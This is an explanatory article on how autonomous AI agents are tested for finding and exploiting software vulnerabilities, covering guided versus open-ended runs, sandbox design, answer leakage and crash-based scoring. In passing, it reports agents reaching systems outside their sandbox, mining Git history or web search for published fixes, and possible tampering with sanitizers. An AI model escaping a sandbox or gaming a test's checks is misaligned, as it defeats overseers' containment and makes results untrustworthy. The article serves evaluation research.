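# Open-ended and guided tests of autonomous AI agents in developer-tool environments

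## What the tests are and what counts as a hint

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command on a computer, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Evaluators test these agents by giving them a task on a sandboxed computer with ordinary developer tools and checking the result. In an open-ended run the agent gets only a broad goal, while in a guided run it also gets a hint, such as the location of a fault or a list of steps. The same model can score very differently in the two kinds of run.

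Suppose an agent is asked to find a security flaw in a program that may have thousands of source files. It has to work out which parts handle data from outsiders, read them, form a suspicion and test it. If one sentence is added to the task naming the function that contains the flaw, the agent can skip nearly all of the searching. Finding the flaw with this hint is therefore much weaker evidence that the agent can find flaws on its own.

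A flaw of this kind is a vulnerability if somebody could use it to make the program do something its owner never intended. Agents can claim vulnerabilities that do not exist, so evaluators usually ask for a proof of concept, which is an input, such as a malformed image file, that shows the flaw is real, most often by crashing the program. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to get something, such as a secret file or control of the machine. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately on 100 real vulnerabilities in compiled programs. The strongest agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, produced a valid proof of concept for 88 and a working exploit for 20.

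### The loop and the first tests

A language model only produces text. A program called the scaffold sends it the goal and a list of permitted actions, extracts the command from its reply, runs it, and adds the output to the model's next input. The commands run in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine with as little connection to other systems as the test allows.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four agents built this way at the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team is now called METR. The researchers wanted to know how close models were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to earn money, buy computing power, install copies of themselves and switch strategies when one failed. The agents combined versions of GPT-4 and Claude with three scaffolds. The twelve tasks ranged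 from searching a file system for a password to obtaining a consenting student's university login with a phishing email. A human judged each of the 48 runs complete, partly complete or not complete.

The agents finished only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, one agent personalized its email using details about a different person with the target's name. Overseers generally didn't help with the work, but they overwrote refusals (ten times in that run) because they were testing ability, not willingness. Kinniment and colleagues warned that the results described those four agents and set no upper bound on what someone could build from the same models.

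A string of failures like that shows little about how far short an agent fell, or at which step it failed. In 2024 evaluators started to vary how much help they gave agents. *Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, broke hacking-contest puzzles into leading questions. *SUPER* (2024), which covers setting up and running code from research repositories, has both full problems that experts solved and smaller problems taken from their solutions.

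*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents at four levels that provide progressively more information. Each of its 1,507 tasks contains a vulnerability that developers have since fixed, and the agent must write a proof of concept for it. At Level 0, the agent gets the source code without a description of the flaw. Level 1 adds the description, Level 2 adds a trace of where the program crashed on a known proof of concept, and Level 3 adds the fix. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the levels "differ only in the information handed to the agent".

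The top and bottom of the ladder match two real situations. In a zero-day setting, the agent gets no information about the flaw. In a one-day setting, it gets what becomes public once the flaw is known, typically the fix. Attackers do study fixes to attack machines that don't have them yet.

### Goal, place, method and feedback

A hint can be the goal, the place to look, the method, or feedback on attempts. An evaluator can give or withhold each one more or less independently.

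Whether a prompt states a goal can strongly affect what agents do. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten models folders of public-service records, such as the papers for a city's budgeting round. Under open-ended prompts like "Do what you want.", the agents opened the records in 96.9% of runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked explicitly for a short summary file, they produced something in 86.0% of runs. Another prompt pointed them to the files without stating a goal: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." For the nine models that could be compared directly, this barely changed the share of runs with any product (19%, against 17% under the open-ended prompts). This inactivity may not carry over to current systems. Most of these models were small or old by late 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4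 under that prompt and so is not one of the nine, worked on a pending item in the records in 87% of its runs.

Hints about where to look vary in how much they narrow the search. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told agents only which Windows component and build to examine. They gave no entry point, class of flaw or earlier report. Naming the component narrows the search only a little, because each component holds between 1,097 and 34,984 functions. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, also describe their test as open-ended, but they give the agent a harness, a small program that feeds inputs into the software by one fixed route, so the agent already knows where the input enters.

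Telling an agent that a flaw exists is also a hint. *PACEbench* (2025) criticizes earlier hacking tests for an "assumption of guilt," in which the evaluator points the agent at a target known to be vulnerable and requires it to break in. Unlike a working security reviewer, who has no such assurance, an agent that knows the flaw is there doesn't have to decide when to stop looking.

Evaluators can give an agent the method without giving it the answer. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent had to estimate population density from images and then choose the best set of channels within a budget. It scored 0.31 on the task's checkpoints without help and 0.62 when given the correct density data. When told instead that this was a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit under a limit), it scored 0.85, but it was using its own faulty data and its final answer was wrong. A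 hint can therefore raise a partial score substantially without producing a correct result. At the other extreme, evaluators can supply tools without saying how to use them, as Carlini, Lucas and colleagues did at Anthropic when they had a model search open-source projects.

Feedback can also be a hint, though people tend to forget it because it arrives during the run and not in the prompt. Wang and colleagues let the agent submit a candidate input, see the program's output and exit code, and try again. Sheng and colleagues also tell the agent whether each reproducible crash is new or a duplicate. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026), which tests agents on code for small hardware devices, makes feedback the main variable. In its hardest setting, the agent submits once and gets no feedback. In its primary setting, the agent may build and test freely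 but never sees the details of the hidden grading. Two further settings supply more guidance. The important distinction is between feedback the agent gets by running the program, which any engineer would have, and feedback from the grader, which exists only in a test.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

"Open-ended" has at least three meanings in the literature, so readers can easily compare results that have little in common.

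In one usage of "open-ended", the agent has no assigned task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) is an example, as are the freest prompts of Kozachek and Srivastava. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) defines open-ended environments as those with "no fixed end state, task horizon, or terminal objective". Such research examines what an agent chooses to do, so success rates hardly apply.

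Security researchers usually call a test open-ended when the agent has a goal but no information about where the flaw lies. Wang and colleagues describe Level 0 this way, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026) uses "open-ended exploration" only for the level that gives the agent the least information.

Elsewhere "open-ended" means that no single correct answer exists. *FrontierCS* (2025) collects 156 computer-science problems, such as packing shapes as densely as possible. Nobody knows the best solutions, but a program can score proposed ones. *FrontierSmith* (2026) generates more problems of that type from ordinary coding exercises. The problem statement may be explicit, and the agent may have nothing to search for. Sheng and colleagues also use the word partly in this sense, since they credit any distinct crash.

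The 2023 report by Kinniment and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into any of these. They called their tasks open-ended in contrast to multiple-choice questions and programming contests, and one of the tasks was to look up a vote count on Wikipedia.

Unless otherwise noted, "open-ended" is used here as the security researchers use it, to mean that the agent gets a broad goal and no information about where or how to reach it. This definition doesn't specify how the test is scored. At Level 0 the agent is free to look for any vulnerability, but the benchmark's standard check passes only an input that crashes the old version of the program and not the repaired one. An agent that finds a different, real flaw that the repair didn't fix therefore fails the check. Sheng and colleagues raise this objection to single-target scoring in general. The written description at Level 1 both helps the agent search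 and identifies which flaw counts, so some of the improvement from Level 0 to Level 1 may come from knowing which flaw counts.

### The guidance effect

The basic quantity in what follows is the guidance effect:

**guidance effect = success rate with the hint − success rate without the hint**

Both rates must come from the same model attempting the same tasks in the same scaffold with the same budget. If the agent attempts each task once in each condition, the effect is the number of tasks it solves only with the hint, minus the number it solves only without it, divided by the total number of tasks. The effect can be negative, and it can be near zero because gains and losses cancel.

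Hints can also make agents perform worse. *InnovatorBench* (2025) reports that agents given the known solution to a machine-learning research problem did better at designing loss and reward functions but worse at preparing data, apparently because they tried to copy the solution exactly and could not code it.

As a hint, Wijayadi and colleagues provided the repaired version of the compiled program, which an agent can compare with the vulnerable one. On 20 matched tasks, the hint raised Codex's exploit rate from 10% to 25%, a guidance effect of 15 percentage points. With the same kind of hint, Codex's rate on the full set of 100 tasks was 20%. Subtracting the unhinted 10% from that figure would give a misleading effect of 10 points, because the two rates come from different sets of tasks. The matched comparison rests on a difference of three tasks (five solved instead of two), so it is better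 evidence that the hint helped than of how much it helped.

Holding the model fixed matters because a hint can suit one model better than another. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), agents managed two simulated workers who buy parts and assemble desk lamps. When given a one-page note on where to buy parts and who could do the wiring, GPT-6.1 Sol went from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial and Claude Opus 5.5 from 2.2 to 4.6, on the same five simulated scenarios. Ahmed and Khalil had revised the note while watching Sol's mistakes, and they say it may favour Sol. Sol's much larger gain is therefore weak evidence that it follows advice better in general.

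The scaffold can produce differences as large as those evaluators hope to measure. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that changing any one component around a coding model can move a benchmark score about as much as moving from one model generation to the next. They work at Tessl, a vendor with a commercial interest in what surrounds the model, but guarding against this effect takes little effort.

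The budget (steps, tokens, time or reasoning effort) may be the easiest thing to get wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that sometimes lacked part of the real physics. On those tasks, a paragraph stating a good strategy improved Claude Opus 5.5's error score by a factor of 2.5. Raising its reasoning effort without the hint improved the score by a factor of 28, with about 13 times as much output. An evaluator who made both changes at once would have credited the hint with a gain that came mostly from longer thinking.

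Matched runs still depend on the hint being correct. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and judged that in 110 of them, the description and the fix both concern a different defect from the one that causes the reference crash. In those tasks, an agent at Level 2 receives a description of one defect and a crash trace from another.

### Why evaluators want both kinds of run

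A guided run isolates a skill. If an agent is told which function is faulty and still cannot write an input that triggers the fault, searching was not its only problem. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), hints on where to look led agents to the decisive evidence more often in all three settings, by 3.2 points on Wikipedia tasks and 16.0 on shopping tasks. Their final decisions improved on the shopping tasks but, on average, not on the Wikipedia tasks. On the Wikipedia tasks, the agents could reach the evidence but reasoned badly about it, which the unhinted score alone would not have shown.

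Weston and colleagues used hints for a similar purpose, to distinguish what a model doesn't think to do from what it can't do. Their strategy hint largely fixed one kind of missing physics for two of the three models but didn't help with a hidden glued joint in the sample. A failure with a hint shows only that this hint was not enough at this budget, not that the model can't do the task. For example, at higher effort and without any hint, Opus's stated ranges contained the true values 97% of the time across all the tasks with missing physics, including those with joints.

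An open-ended run tests whether the agent can combine the skills unaided, by choosing where to begin, dropping a bad lead, and noticing that a crash matters. Kim and colleagues left all of this to the agent so that the result would measure the agent's strategy "rather than a pipeline built around it". Open-ended runs also bear most directly on autonomy, the concern behind the 2023 tests. Guided runs bear more on what a person who already knows something could do with an agent's help, and the one-day setting is a real example.

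To know how often an agent finds the right place unaided, evaluators have to measure the search itself, because the success rates of the two tests aren't enough to calculate it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks when told where the flaw is and on 15% when not. Dividing 15 by 60 gives an estimate of 25%, but this assumes that the flaws it finds unaided are as hard to prove as the ones pointed out to it. They are probably easier, since an obvious flaw tends to be easy both to spot and to trigger. In that case, the agent finds the right place less than 25% of the time.

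## The sandbox, the tools and the scoring

*CyberBinGym* is a good test to follow from start to finish because Wijayadi and colleagues describe the tasks, what they kept out of the sandbox, and how they checked each result.

### One test from start to finish

For each task, the researchers rebuilt an open-source program as it stood before and after its developers fixed a flaw. They gave the agent both compiled versions, without the source code or a description of the flaw. The agent had to use these to produce a crash input and an exploit that worked against a running copy of the old version.

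The sandbox consists of four containers. One is for static analysis, which means studying a program without running it, and holds Ghidra and Radare2, tools that turn machine code back into something readable. Another is for dynamic analysis, which means running the program and watching what it does, and holds the program, the old libraries the program depends on, a debugger and a few tracing tools. The researchers kept these two apart because some of the programs need a system as old as Ubuntu 16.04, while current analysis tools need a much newer one.

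A third container is the victim. It runs the old version of the program as a service, under an account with few privileges, and holds a random secret string, the flag. An agent can read the flag if it manages to run commands there. The fourth container is a proxy and the only one connected to the outside. It allows traffic to the model providers and to the official package repositories for Python, Ubuntu and Debian. The researchers also switched off the agents' built-in web search. In 2026 some agents under test reached systems outside their sandbox, so evaluators have to verify that the isolation works.

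The agent runs commands in a shell and can make up to about 1,000 calls to its model per task. On average, Codex used 286 calls, took roughly two hours and cost $28. The cap limits the work only loosely, since one call can start a long-running command. In one half-hour run with 29 calls, a single Ghidra command took almost eight minutes.

Scoring happens outside the agent's containers. One program runs the crash input on separate builds of both versions, which have extra checks for memory errors and which the agent never sees. Another program compares the agent's submitted flag with the victim's. If they match, the researchers read the log of the run to see how the agent got the flag. An agent can pass the harder flag test while failing the easier crash test. On a task in the PDF library Poppler, Codex took the flag, but the crash input it submitted failed.

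### How the answer leaks in

Old flaws are convenient for testing because somebody has already found the answers, but traces of those answers can end up in the sandbox.

A compiled program can contain clues to where its flaw is. Compilers can leave debug symbols in it, which include the names of its functions and sometimes the line of source code each instruction came from. The builds that researchers use to detect flaws also contain memory checks, and when one of these fails it prints a report naming the function at fault. Wijayadi and colleagues stripped the symbols, rebuilt the programs without the checks, and withheld crash reports, build logs and the original crashing inputs. They seem to have missed some symbols, however. On one networking task, Codex located the repaired code partly by using a companion binary that still had its symbols, and then exploited the flaw.

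Commit history is a larger leak. Most projects use Git, which stores every past change to the code, and a copy set to the day before a fix can still contain the fix among its later commits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this problem in the public containers of SWE-Bench-Pro, a coding benchmark, where ordinary Git commands could reveal later work. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose failures in distributed systems, a scan flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts (28.3%) for looking up later work this way. After the builders deleted the later commits, it flagged 4 (1.1%). The builders also anonymized the names of the working folders, which had contained the original issue number and given agents something to search for.

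That scan searched the logs for the issue number, so it would have missed an agent that browsed the history without mentioning the number. It also doesn't show how much the lookups raised the score. To measure this, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compares success rates on the same tasks with and without the later history.

Some benchmarks, including *VEX-Bench* (2026), remove the commit history altogether. This prevents the agent from finding the fix there, but it also removes information that a real security reviewer would use. When Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unknown flaws in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, the model made no progress by fuzzing (running a program on masses of random inputs) or by reading the code. It then read the commit history, found an old security fix, and looked for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.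 This was fair because no commit fixing the new flaw existed yet. Deleting only the commits that postdate the task keeps this method available.

Web search can return the answer to a task. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reports that some agents searched for an issue number and copied the published fix word for word. The usual remedy is to turn web tools off. *VEX-Bench*, which tests whether agents can tell if a flaw in a software component is exploitable in the program that uses it, leaves them on. Security experts wrote its answers, which were never published, so agents can look up background but not the correct answers.

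Sometimes the task description leaks part of the answer. Of the 120 bug reports in *DistDebug-Bench*, 54 contain the exact name of a file or function in the reference answer. A run that starts from one of those reports is guided, regardless of its label in the benchmark.

Training data is harder to deal with, because no change to the sandbox can remove what a model has already read. *AgentXploit* (2026), a system that tests AI agents by attacking them, runs on a commercial model whose training data its builders cannot inspect, and they do not claim that their results are free of memorization. In one experiment, they removed the names, comments and file paths from the code but kept the flaw, so that the model would be less likely to recognize it. They also require a working attack, which a model cannot produce just by reciting a published description. *DistDebug-Bench* instead tried to measure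 memory by giving GPT-5.4 only the bug report, without code or tools, and left out the 54 reports that contained part of the answer.

Wang and colleagues split the *CyberGym* tasks by whether each flaw was disclosed before or after a model's training data ends. A model that remembers flaws from training should do worse on the later ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reproduced 7.7% and 8.0%. GPT-4.1 dropped from 9.7% to 5.6%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and they conclude that memorization had little effect. This is reasonable for the models whose scores didn't drop, but the later groups held only 88 to 142 flaws, and GPT-4.1 reproduced only eight in its group, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The test is also getting harder to repeat, because the newest flaw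 in the set dates from April 2025 and models trained since then may have seen all of them.

Using a previously unknown flaw avoids the problem, because a model can't have read about a flaw that nobody has described. The model can still draw on its memory of similar flaws, but so can a human expert, and evaluators want to measure this as part of the skill. They also have to confirm that the flaw is new. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *SEC-bench Pro* that their tests found three real flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, one of which proved to be a duplicate.

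### Sanitizers

Scoring needs an oracle, a check that decides whether the agent succeeded. For software flaws, the oracle usually starts with a sanitizer, a compiler option that adds checks around risky operations such as reading from or writing to memory. If the program reads past the end of a buffer, for example, the sanitizer stops it and prints the type of error and the chain of function calls that led there. Without the sanitizer, the program might keep running with corrupted data without showing an error.

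A sanitizer only catches errors that the input triggers. Some flaws depend on timing and don't appear in every run, so Le and colleagues run each proof of concept ten times to check whether a repair has worked. Sanitizer reports are also a poor guide to how serious a flaw is. In one *CyberBinGym* task the report described an invalid read, which sounds fairly harmless, but Claude followed what happened to the memory afterwards and turned the flaw into a controllable write.

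An agent that can change the program under test may also be able to fake or hide a crash. *CyberDual* (2026), in which AI attackers compete with AI code reviewers, credits a crash only if three conditions are met: the operating system reports that the program died from a fatal signal, the sanitizer prints a recognized error, and the call chain passes through the target's code. The grader also checks the reviewers' edits for attempts to disable the sanitizer. According to the paper, these measures still "do not prove that a report is genuine."

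### The differential test

*CyberGym* and *CyberBinGym* use a differential test, which passes an input only if it crashes the old version of the program and not the repaired one. They do this because large programs can crash in many ways, so a crash alone doesn't show that the agent found the intended flaw.

This rule excludes inputs that still crash the fixed version. However, the two versions may differ by more than one fix, and an input that triggers any of the repaired flaws will pass. *CyberFactory* (2026), which uses *CyberGym* to measure agents, is therefore only partly right that the rule "rules out inputs that crash for incidental reasons."

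Ding and Wu measured how often this happens by running the model GLM-5.3 on every *CyberGym* task at Level 1, where the agent gets a description of the flaw. Of its final inputs, 1,286 passed (85.3%). They judged that 89 of these triggered a different flaw, and there was too little evidence to judge another 10. Excluding both groups lowers the score to 78.8%. In one task in HarfBuzz, a text layout library, the intended flaw was in the code for one kind of font table, but the agent's input triggered a flaw in the code for another. The input passed because the later version happened to fix both flaws.

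The test can also reject an input that triggers the right flaw. In a task in rawspeed, a library for reading camera files, the developers had at first added a missing check to only one of two matching branches of the code. The agent's input crashed the old version in the intended place, then the supposedly fixed version too, apparently through the branch that still lacked the check. Ding and Wu judged that 20 of the 149 final inputs that crashed both versions had triggered the intended flaw.

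Their verdicts are estimates. They automatically counted a hit when the crash type and the nearest three function calls matched the reference report. They used a language model to classify nearly all the remaining cases, and nobody has independently validated its classifications. The HarfBuzz case shows that the error is real, but the figure of 89 could be inaccurate.

*CyberBinGym* is probably more exposed to this error than its headline suggests. The source code of its paired versions differs by a median of about 1,000 lines across 30 files, so the newer version could easily include unrelated repairs. Wijayadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test checks how the program exits, not which flaw caused it. Codex's 88 successes are therefore inputs that crash only the old version, and some may have triggered a different flaw from the intended one.

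Lee and colleagues found that the opposite error, rejecting valid successes, was much larger on their targets, two browser engines and the Linux kernel. They graded the same runs in three ways. For Codex running GPT-5.5 on 137 kernel flaws, counting every crash gave 116 successes, a strict differential rule gave 52, and settling the doubtful cases by hand gave 106. Across all agents and targets, the strict rule rejected 204 of 464 valid successes, most often those of the strongest agents, so it would distort a ranking as well as the scores.

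Their strict version of the rule caused part of the loss. It required the repaired program to exit cleanly, so an input failed if the program stopped with a harmless error message or the run broke down for technical reasons. Other inputs failed because the historical fix had left a related flaw in place. The result is therefore less serious for *CyberGym* than a reader might conclude from the figure of 204, but a differential test clearly needs its errors checked again when it is moved to a new kind of software.

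The team's solution adds the latest version of the program, with all later fixes, and has a language model read the output from all three versions. Compared with hand-checked results, 99.1% of the successes the model reported were real, and it found 97.2% of the real ones. However, the team checked its own judge, and a model that reads text written by the agent under test is harder to inspect than a rule based on crashes.

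### Flags and human review

A flag is stronger evidence than a crash because taking one requires control over the program, but it doesn't show how the agent got that control. The agent might find the secret through a mistake in the test environment, or the target might have a built-in feature for running commands. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore reviewed each successful run by hand and rejected flags obtained in either way.

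Capturing the flag without cheating doesn't prove that the agent exploited the flaw the task was built around. In four of its 20 successful runs, Codex judged the repaired flaw too weak to be useful and looked for another, according to labels that GPT-5.6 itself assigned from the logs. This hardly matters for measuring attack ability, since the agent still broke in, but it does matter for measuring whether agents can turn a particular fix into an attack.

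The result also depends on how the evaluators built the target program. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the programs from those 20 tasks with standard compiler protections, Codex exploited only two. Some of that drop may be due to bad luck on a second attempt or technical failures in delivering the attack, but the original 20% is not a success rate against hardened software. Scoring by flag also gives no credit for partial progress, so an agent that gains some control over memory and then gets stuck scores the same as one that never gets past the crash.

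Previously unknown flaws have no repaired version to compare with and usually no flag, so people have to triage the results by deciding which crashes have the same cause, which are new, and which matter for security. In Carlini and colleagues' search, Claude first criticized its own findings, merged duplicates and ranked what was left. Security researchers at Anthropic then checked every flaw in the first round, and outside experts joined as the number of flaws grew.

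Triage can reduce a large number of crashes to a few distinct flaws. While testing agents on known flaws, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired versions. Only 35 of them still crashed the latest versions, and these were traced to nine previously unknown flaws. The differential test had counted all 759 as failures, including the inputs that revealed the new flaws.

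Human review is slow and covers only what the agent reports. Carlini and colleagues designed their review to avoid sending false alarms to volunteer maintainers. This is a sensible aim, but the review doesn't count the flaws the model missed, so it gives a number of confirmed findings without a success rate.

### Why most of the evidence concerns memory errors

Sanitizers are best at detecting mistakes in managing memory, which C and C++ let programmers do directly. A logic error, such as a web application that shows one customer another's invoices, usually leaves the program running normally and triggers no check. To catch it, an automatic grader would need a description of what the program was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory corruption because it is relatively easy to validate.

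The source of the tasks adds to the bias. All of *CyberGym*'s tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and uses sanitizers to detect faults, and *CyberBinGym* took its 100 tasks from *CyberGym*. Both therefore include only flaws that a fuzzer could find and a sanitizer could detect, and agents may do better or worse on other flaws.

Memory errors are still worth measuring because they make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that Wang and colleagues cite. But a high score on these benchmarks is little evidence that an agent can handle weaknesses in cryptography, access control or business logic. Wang and colleagues list logic flaws and cryptographic weaknesses as future work.

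### What "standard tools" means

Papers often say that an agent had "standard tools," which can mean very different things. METR's preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o gave its agents a shell, Python and a way to submit an answer. Carlini and colleagues added debuggers and fuzzers. Wijayadi and colleagues supplied professional tools for reverse-engineering compiled programs. They also ran each model inside a ready-made coding-agent program (Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code), which has its own prompts and methods for editing files and tracking a plan.

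Each added tool does some of the work the agent would otherwise have to do. In one of METR's tasks, the agent has to recover a password from a compiled program without a debugger or Ghidra. With those tools, the same task would mostly test whether the agent could use them.

Fuzzers are a particularly awkward case because an agent that starts one and waits may find a flaw without understanding the code. Lee and colleagues forbid fuzzing because they want success to reflect reasoning about the program. Wijayadi and colleagues allow it because a real attacker would expect to be able to use it. Codex ran a fuzzer called AFL on 34 of the 100 tasks but exploited only six of those, so fuzzing doesn't explain most of its exploits. It may have helped more with finding crashes.

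Instructions for using a tool can matter as much as the tool. Le and colleagues asked agents to repair flaws and told some of them how to build and test the project. In C and C++, this raised the share of repairs that stopped the crash by about 20%. The gain was much smaller in Go and Rust, where projects build in a more uniform way. The instructions spared the agent from working out an unfamiliar build system but revealed nothing about the flaw. A developer on the project would already know the build system, while an outside attacker might not, so whether to include the instructions depends on whom the test is meant to represent.

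The network rules also affect which tools the agent can use. In one *CyberGym* run, the agent tried to inspect a binary file, found the usual viewer missing, and installed it. An agent with access to package repositories can install many missing tools, while one without access is limited to what the evaluator provided. Le and colleagues warn that overly tight permissions can make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, for instance because it can't install something the project needs in order to build. Looser access could let the agent obtain the fix, since repositories also distribute many open-source programs, and a later version of the program under test may contain it.

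The choice of scaffold also affects which tasks an agent solves. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, two made for general coding and two for hacking contests, at about the same cost per task. The scaffolds had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best single result. Some of this gain comes from repetition, since four attempts would solve more tasks than one even with identical scaffolds. Still, a model that fails a task in one scaffold may solve it in another.

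## How results change as the agent is told more

Evaluators can keep the sandbox, tools and scoring fixed and change only what they tell the agent. More information usually raises the success rate, but the effect in published tests ranges from a small loss to a gain of more than 60 percentage points. The effect depends on what the hint contains, how the evaluators score the result, and how well the agent does without help.

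### From the source code alone to the fix

Wang and colleagues ran all four levels of *CyberGym* with GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, a general coding scaffold. At Level 0, with only the source code, the agent reproduced 3.5% of the 1,507 target flaws. At Level 1, which adds a description of the flaw, it reproduced 141, or 9.4%, a guidance effect of about 6 points. It did much better than at Level 1 when it also had the crash trace (Level 2) and then the fix (Level 3).

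The descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, but a typical one gives the flaw's rough location, type and cause. This narrows the search considerably, because the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median fix changes seven lines in one file. In one task the description named the faulty function, and the agent found it by searching the code for words from the description. Wang and colleagues also excluded flaws when the developers had left too little information for a useful description, so the Level 1 hint is probably better than many real reports.

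All this information gained GPT-4.1 only 6 points, partly because the agent still has to build an input that reaches the flaw. For flaws whose reference input is longer than 100 bytes, about two-thirds of the set, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only around 10% of the time even with the description. Knowing the location doesn't help much with constructing a long, mostly valid file. The crash trace helps more directly because it lists the function calls that lead to the crash, and the fix often shows which condition the old program failed to check.

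The description may also help a model recall material from its training data. Between Level 0 and Level 1, GPT-4.1's success rate nearly tripled on flaws disclosed before its training cutoff, while its successes on later flaws rose only from five to eight. But a difference of three tasks is much too small to support any conclusion about memory.

These scores are badly out of date as a measure of what agents can do. Wang and colleagues' best Level 1 result was 22.0%, for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a subset of 300 tasks. In Ding and Wu's 2026 audit, GLM-5.3 passed about 85% of the Level 1 tasks, before correction for passes on the wrong flaw. An agent with that score can gain at most about 15 points from a crash trace and a fix, so Level 0 is now the more informative test for strong models.

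### From the weakness class to the full report

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems, for which the discoverers had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485 per flaw. An agent gets one of four levels of information about the flaw: none, its general class of weakness, the class plus the title of the original report, or the whole report. The title can reveal nearly everything. For Lunary, a platform for AI developers, it includes the fact that a user can delete any organization's project.

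The researchers tested eight agents, with up to three attempts per task. Some ran in commercial coding programs and the others in a simple custom scaffold. The table gives their success rates when they were told the least and when they were told the most.

| Agent | No information | Full report | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 35.0 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 27.5 |
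| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 52.5 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 62.5 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 37.5 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 35.0 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 55.0 |
| Custom, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 37.5 |

The ranking of the agents changes considerably when they are given more information. Codex with o3 ranked first without information and fourth with the full report, while GPT-4.1 found nothing unaided but ranked third with the report. A score with full information therefore appears to be a poor guide to what an agent will find by itself. However, each agent found between zero and five flaws unaided, so that ranking is partly luck.

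The differences also overstate the effect of the report alone. An agent with the full report also gets a program that checks for one specific exploit, along with any details it needs to build that exploit, such as the ID of the Lunary project it must delete. An unaided agent gets credit for any of the flaws recorded for that version of the system, or for visible damage such as making the server unavailable, while an agent with the report must exploit the one flaw the report describes. Codex refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, so its rates partly reflect its willingness to attempt the task.

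Success also rose at the intermediate levels. When told only the class of weakness, the eight agents found flaws worth a total of $18,705, up from $9,700 with no information. These totals count a flaw once for each agent that found it, and a few large rewards could account for much of the rise, so the number of flaws found may not have risen as sharply as the dollar total.

A tester can supply the class of a flaw as a hint without knowing anything about the flaw. There are fewer than 1,000 standard classes, so a tester with enough computing power could run an agent once for each. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a way to get more out of agents. However, nearly all of those guesses would be wrong for any given system, and the experiment supplied only correct ones. The approach would be much less attractive if wrong classes led agents to waste effort or report flaws that don't exist.

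All eight agents also used fewer tokens when given the full report than when given no information, by a factor of about two to nine.

### Steps the agent is told and steps that are only counted

*Cybench*, an earlier benchmark led by some of the same researchers, has 40 puzzles from professional hacking contests, in which the agent has to capture a flag. In an unguided run, the agent gets only that goal. In a guided run, Zhang and colleagues ask it a series of questions, one at a time, that lead up to the flag. The last question is "What is the flag?", so they can compare the share of flags the agent gets in the two kinds of run.

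The questions set the order of work, but they can also give the agent information it failed to find. In one puzzle, the second question asked which file contained a flaw, and an agent running GPT-4o got it wrong. The third question named the file, and the agent answered that question correctly and went on to get the flag.

| Model | Flags, unguided | Flags, guided | Questions answered correctly |
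|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

With one attempt per puzzle, four models captured more flags with guidance, three captured fewer and one captured the same number. Each puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points of a model's score. Across all eight models, the guided runs captured only four more flags than the unguided runs, in 320 attempts each.

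The action budgets help explain this. An unguided agent could take 15 actions, while a guided one could take five per question. A guided agent may have had more actions in total, but it couldn't save them for the hard part, and it had only five for the flag. It isn't clear which kind of run this difference in budgets favours.

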